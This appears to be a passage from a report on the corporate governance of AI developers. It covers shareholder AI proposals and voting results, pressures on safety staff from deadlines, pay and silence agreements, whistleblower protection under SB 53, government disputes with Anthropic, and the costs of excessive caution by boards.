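Shareholders can also put proposals to a vote, although most are only advisory. *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus* (Mishra, 2026) reports that shareholders had filed 18 proposals on AI at major companies by the end of June 2026. Thirteen reached a ballot, where average support was 7.8%, down from 10.4% a year earlier. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Proxy Season Review* (2026) puts average support for all shareholder proposals at 24%. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall,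 2026) gives 27.9% and reports that overall support rose, unlike support for AI proposals.

Founders' votes partly explain this. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), founders hold 60.8% of the votes at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet. The last column of the table shows estimated support among all other shareholders, assuming the founders voted against each proposal and everyone else voted. The Shopify estimate comes from the group that filed the proposal, as BetaKit's *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026) reports.

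| Company | Proposal in 2026 | Support | Support without founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% | About 8% |
| Alphabet | Report on risks from the data used to train AI | 12.3% | About 26% |
| Meta | Report on risks from the data used to train AI | 10.2% | About 26% |
| Shopify | Adopt a responsible AI policy | 13.9% | About 27% |
| Alphabet | Give every share one vote | 31.2% | About 66% |
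| Meta | Give every share one vote | 26.5% | About 68% |

Without the founders' votes, shareholders at Alphabet and Meta would have ended the founders' extra voting rights, but the audit committee proposal at Alphabet would still have failed badly. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and offers a sensible solution, and that they may worry about overloading audit committees. Requests for information get somewhat more support. At Amazon, 18.4% voted for a report on how AI and data centres affect its climate targets. Companies that only use AI also face little pressure. Walmart (2026) reported 4.95% support for a proposal on how AI and automation affect its workers.

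Large investors also press companies outside the annual vote. Nolan (2026), in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that investors managing $1.15 trillion asked Alphabet how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services.

Shareholder proposals may soon become rarer. In November 2025 the SEC stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, four of which still went to a vote, and seven in 2026, none of which did. The SEC is now moving to end federal oversight of such votes, though Microsoft has agreed to preserve its shareholders' proposal rights through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

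Proxy advisers, firms that tell large investors how to vote, have been cautious. Under its 2025 policy, Glass Lewis generally recommends voting against directors over AI only if poor oversight has already caused shareholders material harm. This gives directors little reason to improve oversight before harm occurs. Glass Lewis also plans to stop issuing standard recommendations in 2027, which would leave investors to set their own policies.

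A share listing doesn't bring much of this scrutiny at first. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that none of the recently listed companies that received proposals had listed after 2021. The four proposals that won a majority concerned basic shareholder rights, such as how to elect and remove directors. Anthropic's new shareholders will probably press it about growth sooner than about safety tests. Its board could tell them in advance how long a delay it would accept for safety reasons, but there is no evidence yet on whether investors would tolerate such a delay.

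### Deadlines, small teams and unclear authority

Directors are surveyed about AI far more often than the staff who test it. The 2025 report on AI governance professionals relies on a 2024 survey and mostly describes how companies organise the work. Good surveys of working conditions from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so the evidence comes mainly from older interviews, press reports and public resignations.

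*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees described workplaces organised around product launches, where they struggled to get time for problems that were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Many had to persuade product teams one at a time, and those who raised concerns took a personal risk. The sample is small and predates most of today's safety frameworks, but these problems probably persist.

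Testing deadlines have become tighter at some developers. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for detecting unexpected behaviour.

A company can protect testers from deadline pressure by setting the launch date after the tests finish. Medicine offers some indirect evidence. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that drugs approved just before a regulatory deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The US drug regulator disputed some of the data, and AI tests differ from drug reviews, but deadline pressure seems likely to affect both.

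Safety teams also compete with product teams for computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on controlling very capable AI. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and said it had struggled to get enough. The board could approve the safety team's staff and computing budget separately and ask each quarter what the team received. Directors would then learn quickly if the company broke such a promise, although no study shows that this makes models safer.

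There is better evidence that authority matters. A tester who can only advise depends on a product manager to act, and two executives may each believe that the other can stop a launch. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored American banks on factors including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and a lower risk of extreme losses during it. Cautious banks may have chosen stronger risk officers, but this is some of the best evidence that a risk officer's rank makes a difference. AI developers could similarly give the head of safety an executive's rank and written authority to pause a launch.

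### Pay, departures and legal protection

Many employees of AI developers receive part of their pay in shares. Suppose a safety lead owns 40,000 Anthropic shares, worth $3.3 million at the offering price. If she delays an important model and the share price falls by 10%, she loses about $330,000. Her shares also give her a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but that disaster may never happen, and she would bear the loss from a delay immediately.

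A company could give safety staff more of their pay in cash and keep launch targets out of their bonuses. The audit or safety committee could approve the head of safety's pay, as audit committees often do for the head of internal audit. European banking rules require the pay of risk staff to be independent of the businesses they check, but there is little evidence on whether this changes what those staff report.

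Companies can also use pay to keep people silent after they leave. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

Other departures were more public. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter about how hard it was to act on one's values under constant pressure. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak up. People who leave unhappy don't represent all staff, many of whom stay because they think they are making progress. Still, a director could interview every senior safety employee who leaves, without executives present. These interviews would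 take very little time or money, so boards don't need strong evidence before trying them.

California's SB 53 bars large AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as salespeople, would have to rely on more general laws, as would anyone who reported a smaller danger. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

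Legal protection alone may not be enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of cases where an employee spoke up under their own name, the employee said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. The SEC also pays rewards, but only for reporting violations of securities law, and SB 53 offers no reward for reporting an unsafe model.

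Some evidence also supports internal reporting channels. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that companies whose employees used internal reporting systems more had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, so a board should not assume that a rise in reports is bad news.

### Where the pressures meet

Many staff rarely see the directors they report to, which makes it harder to trust those directors with bad news. In PwC's *Board effectiveness* (2026), 41% of the 520 executives surveyed rated their board's overall effectiveness as good or excellent. The figure was 71% among executives who attended every board meeting and 26% among those who attended some. Executives who see more of the board may understand it better, or they may rate it more highly because they are closer to its members. In either case, a safety lead who never attends has little reason to expect a fair hearing.

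Boards can also create pressure that distorts the reports they receive. *The 2026 AI Board Playbook* (Pellet, 2026) describes companies that tie executives' pay to AI. Juniper Networks based 10% of an annual incentive on a goal called "Win the AI Opportunity", and Qorvo based 20% of a long-term incentive on exploring and deploying AI tools. An executive with such a goal may rush a launch, and testers may shorten their work and soften their report to meet the date. Directors who read that report may then conclude that the goal was safe.

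A compensation committee could withhold part of an executive's bonus if staff skipped required tests, and it could ask the head of safety, rather than the executive, whether staff ran them. There is no good evidence on how well this works for AI.

### Competition and the employees' letter

Competition between developers affects both directors and staff. A developer may want more time for tests but fear losing customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Anthropic gave this kind of reason when it weakened its promise to pause.

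A developer can promise to delay if named rivals do the same, but competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law. A legal minimum that applies to every developer avoids this problem and doesn't rely on trust. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, which vary, so it does little to equalise how much testing they do. Nobody has yet shown that a joint commitment can slow AI developers when they have a strong commercial reason to hurry.

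In July 2026, employees raised the question of speed in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress two months later. The letter may have influenced him, but the attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month and gave every developer a reason to reconsider.

In June 2024, current and former employees of AI developers published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter that asked for anonymous ways to report risks. Letters like this let staff express a general concern without revealing confidential test results, but directors don't have to answer them. Such letters may influence laws more than they influence decisions to launch products. California's SB 53 later required large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A board that receives such a letter could reply in writing and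 say which requests it accepts, so that staff can hold it to its answer.

### Government pressure in both directions

The US government has pressed Anthropic to accept fewer limits on the government's use of Claude. The Defense Department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation that can exclude a firm from defence work. Anthropic sued, and courts initially disagreed over whether to suspend the measures. In October, Hoffman and colleagues still put "Trump risk" in the headline of their report on Anthropic's share filing.

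Such a dispute presents directors with both mission and financial risk. The company may lose a large customer if it keeps its limits, or lose its public purpose if it drops them. A board can decide on these limits before signing a contract and avoid depending too heavily on one government. Anthropic's written limits gave it a position to defend, but they didn't prevent the conflict.

Other parts of government push developers towards more caution. Reuters reported on 30 September 2026 that a Federal Trade Commission official had confirmed an inquiry into AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. States also want stronger safeguards, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Risk, Return High Among Corporate Board Priorities* (2026) notes that Trump issued an order in December 2025 aimed at freezing state AI regulation. A developer may therefore have to satisfy state rules that the federal government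 opposes.

A safety lead who writes a frank memo may worry that investigators will read it, and company lawyers may tell her to say less. The board should make clear that it wants the frank memo anyway. The 2026 Boeing ruling supports this advice for lawsuits over board oversight, but not necessarily for a regulator's investigation.

### The cost of too much caution

Some boards and staff are too cautious about AI. Rama Ramakrishnan, who teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management, told Bloomberg Government that fear of errors leaves some people "literally" paralysed. Alissa Lugo of the research firm Gartner said that some companies stall because they approve uses of AI too slowly. Neil Sahota, a chief AI officer whom Pellet interviewed, argues that a focus on controls can stifle the innovation that would make AI worthwhile.

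PwC reports that S&P 500 companies that invested more than 0.5% of revenue in AI between 2022 and 2025 beat the median shareholder return in their sector by 21%, while those that invested less trailed it by 2%. The comparison excludes companies that build AI, such as Nvidia and Alphabet. The figures are limited evidence for moving faster, because successful companies can afford to invest more and PwC sells advice on adopting AI. They also measure only spending, and a company can spend heavily while testing carefully.

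Delaying an AI system can harm the customers it would help. Suppose a hospital has an AI tool that would find 30 cancers a month that doctors miss. Its risk staff delay the launch by three months to fix a fault that would cause five harmful false alarms a month. The delay prevents 15 false alarms but leaves 90 cancers undetected for longer. The hospital should probably launch the tool with a doctor checking each result, and fix the fault while the tool is in use. Risk staff may still prefer to wait, because people will blame them for the false alarms but not for cancers that nobody knew the tool could have found.

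Boards can reduce this bias by asking staff to estimate the harm from waiting as well as from launching. They can also set a time limit for reviewing low-risk uses, so that a tool for drafting meeting notes doesn't wait behind one used to refuse loans. These measures are sensible, but their effect on AI decisions is largely untested. The argument for speed is weakest when a mistake would be irreversible. The hospital can switch off its tool if the false alarms are worse than expected, but a developer that publishes a dangerous model's weights can't get them back.
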